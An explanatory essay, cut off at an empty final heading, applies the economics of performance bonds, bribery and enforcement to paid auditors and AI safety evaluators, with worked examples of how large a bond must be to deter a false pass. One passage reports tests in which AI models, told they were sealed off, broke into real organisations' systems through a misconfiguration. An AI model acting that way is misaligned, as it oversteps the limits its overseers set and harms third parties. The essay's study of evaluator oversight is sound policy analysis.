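# Performance bonds and forfeitable stakes for auditors and AI safety evaluators

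## Bonds, stakes and the position of a paid evaluator

A performance bond is money that someone pledges as security for a promise and loses if they break it. Builders, notaries, importers and freight brokers all post bonds. A Mesopotamian tablet from around 2750 BC records a contract in which one person answers for another's obligation, and in 1894 the United States Congress required bonds on all federally funded projects. Evaluators such as financial auditors, inspectors and the firms that test AI models for dangerous abilities could post bonds too. An evaluator that vouched for something falsely or carelessly would then forfeit the money. That might make evaluators more honest, or they might just treat the forfeited money as the price of dishonesty.

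### A tester and its client

An AI developer may pay an outside firm to test a model before release. The firm's staff try to get the model to hack, deceive or help with a weapon, then write a report that the developer uses to support the release. The developer will have another model to test in a few months, and the firm will want that job too. This can affect the report's wording even if nobody offers a bribe. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, imagines an auditor that has published an unfavourable report and wonders, "Is my business going to dry up?"

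Irregular, a Tel Aviv company with roughly 45 employees, does this kind of testing for several of the largest developers. Its staff typically tell a model it is in a sealed environment and instruct it to carry out a cyberattack, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. In some of these tests, a misconfiguration left the environment open to the internet, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into the systems of real organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would keep working with Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*.

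The purpose of a bond in a case like that would have depended on what went wrong, since an evaluator can fail in ways that call for quite different treatment.

A paid evaluator can put in too little effort. Careful testing costs money, and the client may not care whether the evaluator spends it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one tester said his team would have to buy information about serious unpublished software flaws on the exploit market, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to test responsibly how models handle them. A frontier developer brushed off the concern. An evaluator in his position could skip the expense with few readers of the report knowing.

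An evaluator can also write something it knows to be false. For example, it might find that a model helps with bioweapons and report that the model doesn't, or leave the finding out. This is fraud, no matter how much effort went into the testing.

Honest error belongs in neither category. An evaluator can take every reasonable care and still be wrong, and in AI testing this must happen often. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to generalize results beyond the specific settings of the test. Taking the stake of an evaluator that worked honestly and carefully is wrongful forfeiture, because it punishes the evaluator for the state of the science.

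The published accounts of the Irregular incidents describe a mistake in running tests, not a false report. It is harder to say whether the mistake was careless. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that his company made an error and that the models then compounded it by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. StartupCafe's account includes the obvious objection that if the test was not meant to reach real systems, someone should have been watching the outbound traffic and stopped the experiment at once. Anthropic spoke of a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which suggests that some of the fault may lie with the client. Anyone in charge of a bond would have had to choose between these readings, and a great deal of money would have depended on the choice.

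Economists call the underlying difficulty a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, depends on the work of another, the agent, but can't see how well the agent is doing it. With a safety report, the public is the principal that matters, although the developer signs the contract and pays the fee. The public sees the conclusion if the developer publishes it, but not the hours worked, the attacks nobody tried, or the draft before the developer commented on it. A bad safety report may never be discovered, because a model that passed a careless test may turn out to be harmless anyway.

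Even when something goes wrong, the public hears about it late. Irregular told four clients about its flaw in late July, and the clients disclosed it separately, with Google last (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). In early August, Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked whether the flaw had affected any other clients. An Irregular spokesperson would not go into details during the investigation. That may be proper, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the evaluator for themselves.

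The usual remedies try to remove the evaluator's reasons for going easy on a client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of the leading AI companies, lists public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and client, and restrictions on selling the client other services. It also mentions that many experts in the field hold equity in these companies, which suggests that such conflicts are common. A stake leaves the evaluator's reasons for leniency in place but adds a sum the evaluator can lose by acting on them.

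### Forms of stake

A forfeitable stake is anything of value that an evaluator has and would lose if found to have committed misconduct. A bond is a stake for which the evaluator deposits or pledges a sum in advance. Several other arrangements have a similar effect, though some were not designed to, and they differ considerably in who controls the money and who bears the loss. The usual arrangements are set out below, though contracts and statutes vary.

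| Form | Who holds the value beforehand | Who decides on forfeiture | Who receives it | Whose wealth is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | An escrow agent, a regulator or the client | Whoever the deposit agreement names, often an arbitrator or regulator | Whoever the agreement names: victims, the client, a public fund | The evaluator's, up to the deposit |
| Surety bond | The evaluator; a third party, the surety, promises to pay | The surety examines the claim; a court settles disputes | The party the bond protects | The evaluator's and often its owners'; the surety's if they cannot repay |
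| Liability insurance | The insurer, which pools premiums from many firms | The insurer, or a court | The injured party | Mostly the insurer's |
| Legal liability | The evaluator | A court | The party that sues and wins | The evaluator's, up to what it owns |
| Deferred pay | The employer or client; the recipient, once it has paid out | The employer or client, under the contract | The employer or client | The individual's or the firm's |
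| Licence or reputation | Nobody; it consists of future income | A regulator, for a licence; customers, for a reputation | Nobody, though rivals pick up the work | The evaluator's owners and staff |

Deferred pay can discourage an evaluator from reporting bad news if the developer controls the money. For example, a developer might withhold a third of the fee for two years, then keep it if it judges the work inadequate. Deferred pay makes more sense inside the evaluating firm, where the partners can withhold or reclaim the bonus of a colleague who signed a careless report, or where a regulator decides whether the money is released.

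A licence acts as a stake through rent, meaning income above what the evaluator could earn elsewhere. A firm that earns $500,000 a year more with its licence than without it stands to lose that income, even if it has deposited nothing. Reputation works in the same way but has a particular weakness here, because the evaluator's customers are the developers. A reputation for severity may please the public but lose the firm its contracts. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators dependent on the large labs for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

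What triggers payment on a bond matters as much as the amount. Cleaning and home-care firms buy bonds that cover theft by their employees, but a client can collect only after a court has convicted the employee, so a dishonest cleaner has little to fear from the bond unless the police build a case. European banks issue guarantees under which the bank pays on the client's own verified statement that the other side has defaulted, so an honest contractor can lose the money to a client who is merely annoyed. The trigger for any evaluator's bond has to fall somewhere between these two, and changing it affects both the detection probability (the chance that someone finds, proves and punishes misconduct) and the risk of wrongful forfeiture.

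### Why a surety bond is not insurance

Surety bonds and liability insurance differ in who ultimately bears the loss. People easily confuse them because in both cases a firm pays a yearly premium and a large financial company promises to pay if things go wrong.

A surety bond has three parties. The North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Surety Bonds* gives the standard names: the principal has agreed to fulfil the obligation, the obligee is the party the bond protects, and the surety is the insurance company that issues the bond. (The word "principal" is a trap. In surety law it means the party doing the work, whom economists would call the agent. "Bonded party" is safer.)

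Suppose an evaluator takes out a $1,000,000 bond in favour of a public compensation fund and pays a premium of 2 per cent, or $20,000. It then signs off a model it has barely tested. The fund claims the full amount. The surety investigates, finds the claim valid and pays the fund, then bills the evaluator for the same sum. Including the premium, the evaluator loses $1,020,000 before legal fees.

If the same evaluator instead had a liability policy with the same premium and a $50,000 deductible (the part of any claim that the evaluator pays itself), the insurer would pay the other $950,000 and absorb that loss. The evaluator would lose $70,000 in premium and deductible, and its future premiums would probably go up. The fund receives $1 million either way, so a regulator that cares only about compensation might be indifferent between the bond and the policy, but they differ greatly as deterrents.

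According to slides by the insurance broker HUB International, insurers expect losses and set premiums by how likely those losses are, while sureties expect no losses and charge the premium as a fee for extending credit. The bonded party must repay the surety for any claim paid, even if it never signed an agreement to do so, according to Insurance Journal's *Understanding the Claim Process for Bonds vs. Insurance* (2021).

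Sureties usually want the owners to sign anyway, because a small company may have nothing to repay them with. If the evaluator in the example owns only $300,000, the surety is $700,000 short and will look to the owners for the rest. Bryant Surety Bonds' *What is a Surety Bond Indemnity Agreement?* explains that the owners' spouses typically have to sign too, even if they have no part in the business, because owners have been known to move assets into a spouse's name. Once the company and everyone who signed have run out of money, the evaluator is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, so a larger penalty no longer deters it. The surety bears the remaining loss, so it checks a firm's claim history, credit and accounts before it writes the bond.

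Insurance can impose some discipline, because an insurer can inspect its customers, raise their premiums or refuse to cover them. Liability policies also commonly exclude deliberate fraud, so an evaluator that lied might still have to pay. Insurance therefore most benefits evaluators that are lazy rather than dishonest.

### Price or sanction

An evaluator might regard a $1,000,000 forfeiture as a disgrace to avoid or as an ordinary business cost. The standard terms for this difference, "sanctions" and "prices", come from Robert Cooter, a law professor at Berkeley. In *Prices and Sanctions*, Cooter (1984) argued that lawyers tend to see law as commands backed by threats, that economists tend to see it as a list of official prices for harmful acts, and that each group misses what the other has noticed.

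*Regulation* magazine's *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985) summarizes the article and gives his definitions. A price is money that someone pays for doing what the rules permit, and a sanction is a penalty for doing what they forbid. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?* illustrates the difference with illegal parking and drunk driving. Both can lead to a fine, but many motorists think of the parking fine as the cost of a convenience, and courts rarely raise it for repeat offenders, whereas they readily raise the penalty for a second drunk-driving offence.

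A price also rises gradually with the amount of the activity, whereas a sanction exposes anyone who steps over the forbidden line to the full penalty. Cooter predicted that a moderately larger sanction, or a moderately better chance of catching offenders, would change behaviour little, because the typical sanction is more than enough to deter most people and few are close to indifferent. Moving the line would change behaviour a lot. People do respond when the amount of a price changes, because many of them are weighing costs against benefits at the margin.

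He suggested identifying which of the two a law imposes by what the payment depends on. A price generally varies with the harm and not with the offender's state of mind, while a sanction usually increases if the act was deliberate and need not vary with the harm. By this criterion, strict liability, under which a person pays for harm however careful they were, is a price, and liability for negligence is a sanction.

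The same $1,000,000 deposit can be a price or a sanction, depending on what triggers forfeiture. It is a price if the evaluator forfeits money in proportion to the damage whenever a model it approved causes harm, because the evaluator is then allowed to be wrong as long as it pays a known rate. It is a sanction if the evaluator forfeits the whole deposit when it is found to have lied or cut corners, and nothing otherwise.

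Cooter recommended sanctions when officials know what good conduct looks like but can't measure the harm in each case, and prices when they can measure the harm but don't know the right level of conduct. AI evaluation doesn't fit either case very well. The harm from one bad report is almost impossible to measure, which favours a sanction. But a sanction needs an agreed standard of careful testing, and NPR found evaluators working without a uniform set of rules.

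People may not treat a penalty as a sanction just because it is called one. Living Economics notes that some people discount the penalty by the chance of being caught and then choose how far to comply. An evaluator with a $1,000,000 bond and a one-in-fifty chance of being caught would calculate an expected penalty of $20,000, and it may well gain more than that from a lenient report.

The general worry about stakes therefore comes down to whether misconduct falls when the stake rises, and whether the evaluator starts to treat the forfeited stake as a fee that permits misconduct. Evidence can answer both questions.

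A stake might work purely as a price and still reduce misconduct if it is large enough. It might also cause crowding out, in which attaching money to an act weakens a moral or social motive. Misconduct could then rise, as lateness did in a well-known study of day-care centres that began fining parents. To detect crowding out, researchers have to compare a small stake with no stake and observe what people do after the stake is removed.

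Cooter's prediction also complicates the first question. If doubling a bond from $1,000,000 to $2,000,000 doesn't change how evaluators behave, they may be ignoring the bond because nobody ever collects on it, or it may be a sanction that had already deterred nearly everyone at $1,000,000. Telling these cases apart requires an independent measure of how much misconduct there is.

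## The size of bond that makes misconduct unprofitable

How large a stake has to be depends on how much misconduct pays and how likely it is to be caught. The standard calculation comes from *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), on how a government could pay police officers and inspectors so that they would turn down bribes. It assumes that enforcers care only about money. Real evaluators usually have a conscience too, but leaving it out makes it easier to see what a stake can do by itself.

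### Paying enforcers more, and selling them the job

Suppose an inspector earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere, and someone offers a bribe b. With probability p the government finds out. The inspector then loses both the bribe and the job and goes off to earn v. Otherwise the inspector keeps the wage and the bribe. Olken, in his *Corruption Lecture* at MIT, writes down the wage at which the inspector doesn't care either way:

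w = pv + (1 − p)(b + w)

Collecting the terms in w gives

w − v = b(1 − p)/p

The left-hand side is the inspector's rent. If the bribe is $10,000 and the government catches one bribe-taker in ten, the rent has to be $90,000. If it catches half of them, $10,000 is enough.

Paying every inspector an extra $90,000 is expensive, so Becker and Stigler suggested that the government charge new inspectors the same amount to take the job. This entry fee works as a bond. Inspectors would earn it back through the high wage and end up with no more than the market rate overall.

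In theory, this arrangement deters misconduct at almost no cost, because the government can keep cutting audits as long as it raises the entry fee to match. But Olken points out that a government selling jobs at high prices would want to fire honest inspectors and sell their jobs again, so he concludes that the best detection probability in practice is above zero.

### The no-shirk condition

*Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) includes the bond explicitly in its model. The model is about an employer and a worker who may shirk, but the same algebra applies to an evaluator that skips its tests.

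All amounts are in units of what shirking is worth to the worker, so a shirker gains 1. At the start the worker posts a bond b. The firm pays a wage w and spends m per worker on monitoring, which catches a shirker with probability p(m). Extra monitoring catches more shirkers, with diminishing returns. Even a firm that spends nothing on monitoring will notice shirking in the ordinary course of business with probability p*. A worker who is caught loses the wage and the bond but immediately finds another job paying r, the least that anyone would work for.

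An honest worker ends the period with the wage and the returned bond, w + b. A shirker gets 1 for certain, plus w + b if the firm notices nothing, or r if it does. The worker therefore prefers to work when

w + b ≥ 1 + (1 − p)(w + b) + pr

This is the no-shirk condition. Subtracting (1 − p)(w + b) from both sides leaves

p(w + b) ≥ 1 + pr

Moving pr to the left and dividing by p gives

b + (w − r) ≥ 1/p

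The left-hand side is now everything the worker stands to lose, the bond plus the rent. The right-hand side is the gain from shirking divided by the chance of detection.

The firm then chooses the cheapest way to satisfy the condition. Each worker costs it w + m. The bond doesn't appear in the firm's costs or its income, because the firm gives it back to everyone who works, and when the condition holds everyone works. A bigger bond is therefore free to the firm, whereas higher wages and more monitoring are not. So the firm cuts the wage to r and monitoring to zero. The rent disappears, the detection probability falls to p*, and what remains is

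b ≥ 1/p*

If a firm would detect one shirker in a hundred without monitoring, it requires a bond worth a hundred times the gain from shirking and does no monitoring.

Becker had similarly concluded in 1968 that the cheapest way to deter crime is to combine a tiny chance of detection with an enormous punishment. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm phrased this as advice to "hang tax evaders with probability zero".

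Dickens and colleagues derived the result because real firms don't follow it. Employers check every expense claim, whereas the model implies that they should check a few and impose ruinous penalties on anyone caught cheating. American businesses were spending about $12 billion a year on security. Dickens and colleagues suspected that the main reasons were that courts won't enforce large penalties and workers resent them.

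If the bond can't reach 1/p*, the firm has to make up the difference with rent, monitoring or both. This seems to me the most useful part of the model for thinking about evaluators, since it puts three different policies into one inequality.

### Income as an implicit bond

In the no-shirk condition, a dollar of rent deters shirking as much as a dollar of bond. Polinsky and Shavell (2001) make the same point about enforcers in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*. A government can fine enforcers only as much as they own, but it can give them more to lose by paying them more, at taxpayers' expense.

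Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz built a theory of unemployment on this idea in 1984. If one firm pays above the going rate, its workers fear dismissal. If every firm does so, a dismissed worker could earn the same elsewhere, but high wages also reduce hiring, so the worker has to spend time unemployed first. The prospect of that wait deters shirking. Similarly, the threat of losing a licence does little to deter an evaluator if a struck-off firm can reopen under another name the following month, because it would lose little income.

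Deferring pay gives workers a stake without raising their total pay over a career. The labour economist Edward Lazear analysed firms that pay workers less than they are worth early on and more later. The early shortfall accumulates into something like a bond. *An Income-Satiation Model of Efficiency Wages* (Rasmusen, 1992) describes an extreme case in which the worker gets nothing in the first period, or even pays to work, and gets more than the market rate in the second.

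Deferred pay deters misconduct poorly at the start and end of a career. *Performance Bonds for Bankers* (Mehran and Tracy, 2016) proposes similar bonds for bank staff, but Mehran and Tracy conceded in reply to a reader that recent hires would not have built up much to lose. In Rasmusen's version of the bonding model, the worker steals in the final period because the firm has no later pay to withhold. A pension that workers can lose after leaving would help with this final-period problem. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies the theory to police pensions.

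Linda DeAngelo applied similar reasoning to accounting firms in 1981. An auditor that has worked for a client for some years knows its books and can do the next audit more cheaply than a newcomer, so it earns a rent on that client. If it covers up a problem for one client and the others find out, it may lose its rents on all of them. A large audit firm therefore has more to lose than a small one. If each client is worth $500,000 in rent, a firm with 61 clients that gives in to one of them risks $30 million on the other 60, while a firm with five clients risks $2 million.

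DeAngelo's argument assumes that the other clients will leave when they hear about the cover-up. That is plausible for companies that buy audits to reassure investors, because investors will discount a report from a discredited firm. It is less plausible for AI developers who want a lenient tester. The argument also assumes that each client is a small part of the business, but an evaluator that works for three or four frontier developers depends heavily on each of them for income.

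Rasmusen adds another reason why good pay might keep people honest: the more money people have, the less they value extra money. In his numerical example, a theft is worth as much as the worker's outside wage, and raising pay from 0.78 to 1.15 times that wage is enough to prevent it. The effect requires part of the punishment to be non-monetary, such as prison or shame. It therefore applies better to individual testers than to the companies that employ them, and posting a bond would not produce it.

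### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer wants a dangerous model to pass its evaluation. If the evaluator falsely passes the model, the developer will reward the evaluator with future contracts worth $3 million in profit, which the evaluator keeps even if the truth comes out later. The probability that the false pass is detected is 0.1.

With no licence and no risk of error by the authorities, the evaluator's expected loss from a false pass is a tenth of its stake. The stake must therefore be at least $3 million divided by 0.1, or $30 million. (If discovery also wiped out the contracts, Becker and Stigler's formula would apply and $27 million would be enough.)

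If the evaluator's licence lets it earn $10 million more than it could without one, and it would lose the licence along with the bond, that loss counts towards the $30 million. The bond then only needs to be $20 million.

Next, allow for wrongful forfeiture. Suppose an honest, careful evaluator still has a 2 per cent chance of losing everything on each job, because a model it passed later causes harm and the tribunal blames the test. Call this probability q. Honest work now has an expected cost of q times the stake, and a false pass has an expected cost of p times the stake. Only the difference between them deters, so the condition becomes

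(p − q)(bond + licence) ≥ gain

With p − q at 0.08, the total stake has to be $37.5 million and the bond $27.5 million. An honest evaluator expects to lose 2 per cent of $37.5 million, or $0.75 million, on every job, and will leave the business unless its fee covers that loss.

Polinsky and Shavell use the same arithmetic for cases where corrupt police might frame innocent people. If offenders expect to pay $1,000 in fines and innocent people expect to pay $200, committing the offence costs only $800 more than obeying the law.

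The bond grows quickly as q approaches p. At q = 0.05 the total stake is $60 million, and an honest evaluator expects to lose $3 million per job, as much as the false pass was worth. At q = 0.1 no bond can deter misconduct, because honest and dishonest evaluators forfeit their stakes equally often.

Dickens and colleagues doubted that wrongful forfeiture explains much of the monitoring that firms do. If a firm has a test that never implicates an innocent worker, it can rely on that test and keep the bond large, even if the test rarely catches shirkers. An evaluator's own records might provide such a test for fabricated results, if they contradict the report. It's hard to think of one for carelessness, since experts don't agree on what a careful evaluation involves.

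Suppose instead that someone catches half of all false passes and never blames an honest evaluator. The necessary stake then falls to $6 million, which the licence alone covers, so the bond can be zero. Raising detection from 10 to 50 per cent therefore removes the need for a $20 million bond. Whether this saves money depends on what it costs to repeat evaluations or investigate complaints, which the model does not specify.

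The example also assumes that the probability of detection is fixed and that everybody knows it. If the true probability is 0.05 rather than 0.1, the required stake doubles from $30 million to $60 million. Nobody has a good estimate of how many misleading safety reports would be detected.

Olken also considers the case where detection gets harder as corruption spreads, perhaps because corrupt officials don't report each other. In his simplest version, the detection probability equals the share of officials who are honest. If one official in ten is corrupt, a rent worth a ninth of the bribe keeps the rest honest, but if nine in ten are corrupt, the rent must be nine times the bribe. A stake that deters misconduct in a mostly honest trade could therefore be far too small in a mostly corrupt one, and a temporary crackdown could have permanent effects by making a corrupt trade mostly honest.

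A bond large enough for one job can also be too small for many. Suppose the evaluator with the $30 million stake does 20 evaluations a year and gives a false pass every time, gaining $60 million in total. If each false pass has an independent one-in-ten chance of discovery, the chance that at least one is discovered is about 88 per cent, but the evaluator can lose its stake only once. Its expected loss is about $26 million, so giving 20 false passes is profitable, although giving one only breaks even.

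Stigler made a related point in 1970. A thief who already faces the maximum penalty for stealing $10 may as well steal $10,000. Dickens and colleagues note that a firm can avoid this problem by taking a larger share of the bond for more serious offences. An evaluator would then lose part of its bond for one bad report, and the rest would stay at risk for its other reports. But the partial forfeiture alone must then make the first offence unprofitable, so the whole bond has to be larger.

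### When the developer can pay

So far the developer has offered only future contracts. With a stake of exactly $30 million, the evaluator would expect to break even by giving a false pass in return for those contracts, so any side payment would make the false pass profitable. That payment could be cash, an investment, an inflated consulting fee or a job for the founder.

Suppose a regulator raises the stake to $100 million. At a detection probability of 0.1, a false pass has an expected cost of $10 million. The contracts cover $3 million of that, so the smallest bribe that works is $7 million. This may deter a small developer, but a developer for which the release is worth $200 million would readily pay it. The stake would have to be just over $2 billion to make the false pass unprofitable for that developer and the evaluator together, which is more than any evaluator of this kind could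 plausibly post.

Polinsky and Shavell worked out the general case for an offender and a law enforcer. The enforcer accepts a bribe only if it covers the risk of a fine for bribery and any reward for reporting the offence. The offender pays only if the bribe, plus the risk of a fine for bribery, comes to less than the fine for the original offence. Bribery happens whenever there is room for a deal, that is, when

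chance of detecting the bribe × (enforcer's fine + offender's fine) < fine avoided − reward forgone

In one numerical example, the fine for the original offence is $10,000, the authorities detect one bribe in ten, and each party to a detected bribe pays a further $10,000. The enforcer gets $638 for reporting an offender. The enforcer won't accept a bribe of less than about $1,820, the offender will pay up to $10,000, and they settle on $7,546. Without the penalties for bribery and the reward for reporting, the bribe would have been $7,000, so these measures raise its price slightly but don't prevent it.

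Controls on corruption still do some good, because they make bribes more expensive and so make the original offence less attractive. Without the controls, having to pay a bribe deters anyone who would gain less than $539 from the offence. With them, and slightly more policing, the threshold rises to $935. By the same logic, an evaluator's bond could discourage a developer from releasing a dangerous model that is only marginally profitable, even if it wouldn't stop the release of a lucrative one.

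The formula adds the two fines together, so a dollar of expected penalty deters as much when it falls on the party paying the bribe as when it falls on the party taking it. The developer usually has far more money to lose, so for a valuable release, bonding only the evaluator relies on the poorer party for nearly all the deterrence. In the $200 million example, the original $30 million stake would be enough if the developer itself stood to lose $2 billion on discovery.

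Another approach is to pay enforcers for what they find. Becker and Stigler preferred this to penalties for misconduct, and *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* quotes them as favouring the incentive that "rewards success". Garoupa and Klerman's *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* describes Becker and Stigler's proposal to let private enforcers compete and keep the fines. An enforcer who can collect a $10,000 fine has no reason to accept a smaller bribe.

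Garoupa and Klerman also show how competition among enforcers can prevent bribery without a large reward. If many enforcers know about an offence, bribing one of them is pointless because another can still prosecute, but competition doesn't help if only one knows. Something similar should hold for AI testing. If four firms have access to a developer's model and each is free to publish, the developer has to bribe all four instead of just one.

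### Extortion and false alarms

Rewards for finding violations give enforcers a reason to invent them. Polinsky and Shavell distinguish framing, in which an enforcer reports an innocent person to collect the reward, from extortion, in which the enforcer takes money for not doing so. In the numerical example above, stopping bribery would take a reward of $8,000. But given the penalties for framing and the chance of discovery, any reward above $638 makes framing worthwhile. The best policy in the example is to set the reward at $638 and tolerate bribery. When Polinsky and Shavell make framing opportunities rarer and give the enforcer less bargaining power, the best reward rises to $9,600. Bribery stops, but innocent people whom an enforcer could frame each pay $9,386 to avoid being framed.

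Polinsky and Shavell's oddest result is that the state shouldn't punish extortion at all. If the penalty fails to deter, innocent people pay the extortioner and sometimes also a fine for having paid. If it does deter, the enforcer frames them instead, which is worse for them. The result depends on framing being easy and on the victim knowing that the threat is real. They say punishing extortion may make sense if enforcers have to work to set up a frame, or if many of them are bluffing. They recommend the maximum penalty for framing itself.

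An evaluator could extort money from a developer by threatening to report a dangerous ability that the model doesn't have. A bond that the evaluator forfeits only for false passes does nothing to prevent this. Even an evaluator that would never extort anyone might fail models without justification, because doing so wouldn't put its bond at risk. This is defensive reporting. Making the bond forfeitable for false failures as well would make the extortion threat less credible, but someone would then have to judge whether an alarming finding was wrong, for a model that the developer may never have released.

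### The price of a false pass

An evaluator that cares only about money will give a false pass to anyone who offers more than (p − q) times its stake. For this evaluator, the bond acts as a price. Cooter's criterion would class a fixed forfeiture for breaking a rule as a sanction, but that label doesn't change the evaluator's calculation.

A price can still prevent misconduct if nobody is willing to pay it. When the evaluator's expected loss is far above any plausible bribe, making the bond bigger changes very little, much as Cooter expected of sanctions. When the expected loss is only just above the bribe on offer, a slightly larger bribe or a slightly smaller chance of discovery is enough to change the evaluator's mind. If a regulator halves the chance of catching a false pass, it halves the expected loss, even though the bond is still $30 million.

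## Why a bond of that size is hard to use

A large bond is the cheapest deterrent in the no-shirk model, yet employers hardly ever ask for one and instead pay people to monitor workers. Dickens and colleagues counted about 7 per cent of American private-sector workers outside farming as supervisors or inspectors. Bank of America had 20 people monitoring the 3,500 staff of its credit card business, at a cost of roughly $1 million a year.

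When monitoring is too expensive, firms tend to tolerate misconduct. In the 1980s, employees were choosing flights to collect frequent-flyer miles for themselves, and experts estimated that companies could save up to $3 billion a year by claiming the miles. One oil company had three clerks working on this full time. Most large companies gave up, and none announced spot checks with severe penalties, the policy that follows from the model.

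Dickens and colleagues considered several explanations. Some of them apply more to evaluators than to employees.

### Why employers don't ask for bonds

Honest workers might fear losing the bond by mistake. A 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000 costs $1,000 on average, but someone whose life savings are in the bond would want much more than that to accept the risk. The firm might then save money by asking for a smaller bond and monitoring more accurately. Dickens and colleagues doubted this. Besides their argument that one reliable test is enough, they pointed out that workers strenuously object to computer monitoring, even though it ought to protect the innocent. That is weak evidence, since people can dislike being watched for other reasons. Nobody has a reliable test for careless evaluation, so the fear of wrongful forfeiture is a better argument against bonds for evaluators than against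 bonds for cashiers.

Dickens and colleagues rejected another explanation, that workers lack the cash to post a bond. If that were the obstacle, firms would take whatever cash new workers had, or pay them nothing for the first few months, and firms rarely do either.

Dickens and colleagues took more seriously the employer's temptation to seize the bond. Once a worker has handed over $10,000, the firm can accuse him of shirking and keep the money. Giving forfeited bonds to charity, as baseball teams do with players' fines, would not solve the problem, because an employer that gains nothing from a forfeiture can still gain from threatening one. It can tell the worker that his bond will go to the Red Cross unless he works harder or accepts lower pay. Dickens and colleagues doubt that a reader would trust them with $10,000 that they could only give to charity if they were well placed to ask the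 reader for a favour.

Even so, they doubted that this temptation limits the typical employer. If it did, large firms with reputations to protect could ask for bigger bonds and pay lower wages than small firms, but large firms pay higher wages. The temptation is a greater worry for an evaluator whose client holds the bond, because the favour the client wants will be a kinder report, which is the misconduct the bond was supposed to prevent.

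English and American courts refuse to enforce a contract term that makes someone pay much more for a breach than the breach cost the other side. A bond has to do this to deter shirking when detection is unlikely. If shirking costs the firm $1,000, earns the worker the same amount and is detected one time in a hundred, the bond has to be $100,000, which a court would probably call a penalty. Early English law did allow "penal bonds", which fell due in full on any breach, but judges often softened them and legislatures in both countries eventually prohibited them.

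However, courts have traditionally let firms dismiss a shirker even if he loses far more in seniority pay than his shirking cost the firm. This may be why employers threaten dismissal rather than forfeiture. Dickens and colleagues found the legal explanation plausible, but noted that there were few lawsuits about the rule, when there would be many if it often constrained employers.

They suspected that resentment matters most. Asking for a bond tells workers that the firm doesn't trust them, and workers who feel insulted may put in less effort. The people in charge of discipline also hesitate to impose a punishment that seems worse than the offence. This reluctance undermines the formula for the size of the bond, which assumes that the probability of detection doesn't depend on the penalty. Suppose a disciplinary panel would take a $3 million bond in one out of ten cases of misconduct, but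 would take a $30 million bond in only one out of a hundred because it is uneasy about ruining a firm. The expected loss is $300,000 either way, so the extra $27 million adds no deterrence.

### What a statute and a tribunal would change

A law could set the bond amount and let an independent tribunal decide on forfeiture. That would largely remove the problem with penalty clauses, because courts object to penalties that private parties write into contracts. An American court might still ask whether the forfeiture was an excessive fine.

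The temptation to seize the bond would also weaken, provided that the tribunal's members get nothing from the forfeiture and want nothing from the evaluator. It wouldn't disappear, because anyone who can file a complaint could use the threat of one as leverage, including a client that knows of an embarrassing but innocent mistake. The tribunal would need a way to dismiss weak complaints quickly, and perhaps to penalise people who bring false ones.

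Evaluators might resent a public penalty less than a private one, especially if it applied to all their competitors. But the members of a tribunal can be as reluctant to ruin a firm as any personnel manager. They can also make honest mistakes, so their independence prevents bad-faith forfeitures but not mistaken ones. And an evaluator without enough money can't pay, even if the law requires it to.

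### Firms with too little to lose

Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause will take too many risks and too little care. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because he loses everything in both cases.

Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm and y the firm's assets. Society would like the firm to minimise

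x + p(x)h

but a firm that is liable for every accident minimises

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

If y is smaller than h, each dollar the firm spends on care saves it less than it saves society as a whole, so the firm spends too little.

For example, suppose spending $5,000 on care reduces the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10 to 2 per cent. The care is worth taking, because it prevents $8,000 of expected harm. But a firm with only $30,000 in assets would reduce its own expected loss by just $2,400, from $3,000 to $600, so it won't spend the $5,000. It will take care only if its assets exceed $62,500, since 8 per cent of that is $5,000.

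Now suppose the firm pays only if it was negligent. Spending the $5,000 on care then frees it from liability, instead of leaving it with a 2 per cent chance of having to pay. This cuts its expected loss by 10 per cent of its assets rather than 8 per cent, so it takes care once it owns more than $50,000. Shavell proved more generally that firms need fewer assets to have reason to take proper care under a negligence rule than under strict liability. A small bond therefore deters more when the evaluator forfeits it for carelessness than for any bad outcome. But the result assumes that the court can recognise proper care.

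A regulator could require anyone entering a risky trade to have a certain amount of wealth, which is close to requiring a bond. Shavell (2005) examined this rule in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*. The rule excludes the people who would take the least care, but also poor people whose work would do more good than harm.

Shavell showed that the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm a firm could cause. Firms with assets just below that amount already have nearly the right incentives, so letting them operate does almost no damage, and some of them will do valuable work. His earlier article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but has an expected accident cost of only $100,000, because accidents are rare. Requiring $2 million of assets would shut out owners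 who would gladly pay the $100,000. By the same reasoning, a bond equal to the greatest harm a bad report could cause would be too large, even if some evaluators could afford it.

Large firms have this problem too. The four largest audit firms each had annual revenues approaching $20 billion when Cunningham discussed them in *Securitizing Audit Failure Risk* (2007). He cites estimates that damages of between $454 million and $2.15 billion would probably lead such a firm to dissolve. Since the four firms audited most of the world's public companies, regulators had good reason to avoid ruining one, and Cunningham worried that the firms' partners and staff might realise this.

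### What an auditor's wealth is worth to its clients

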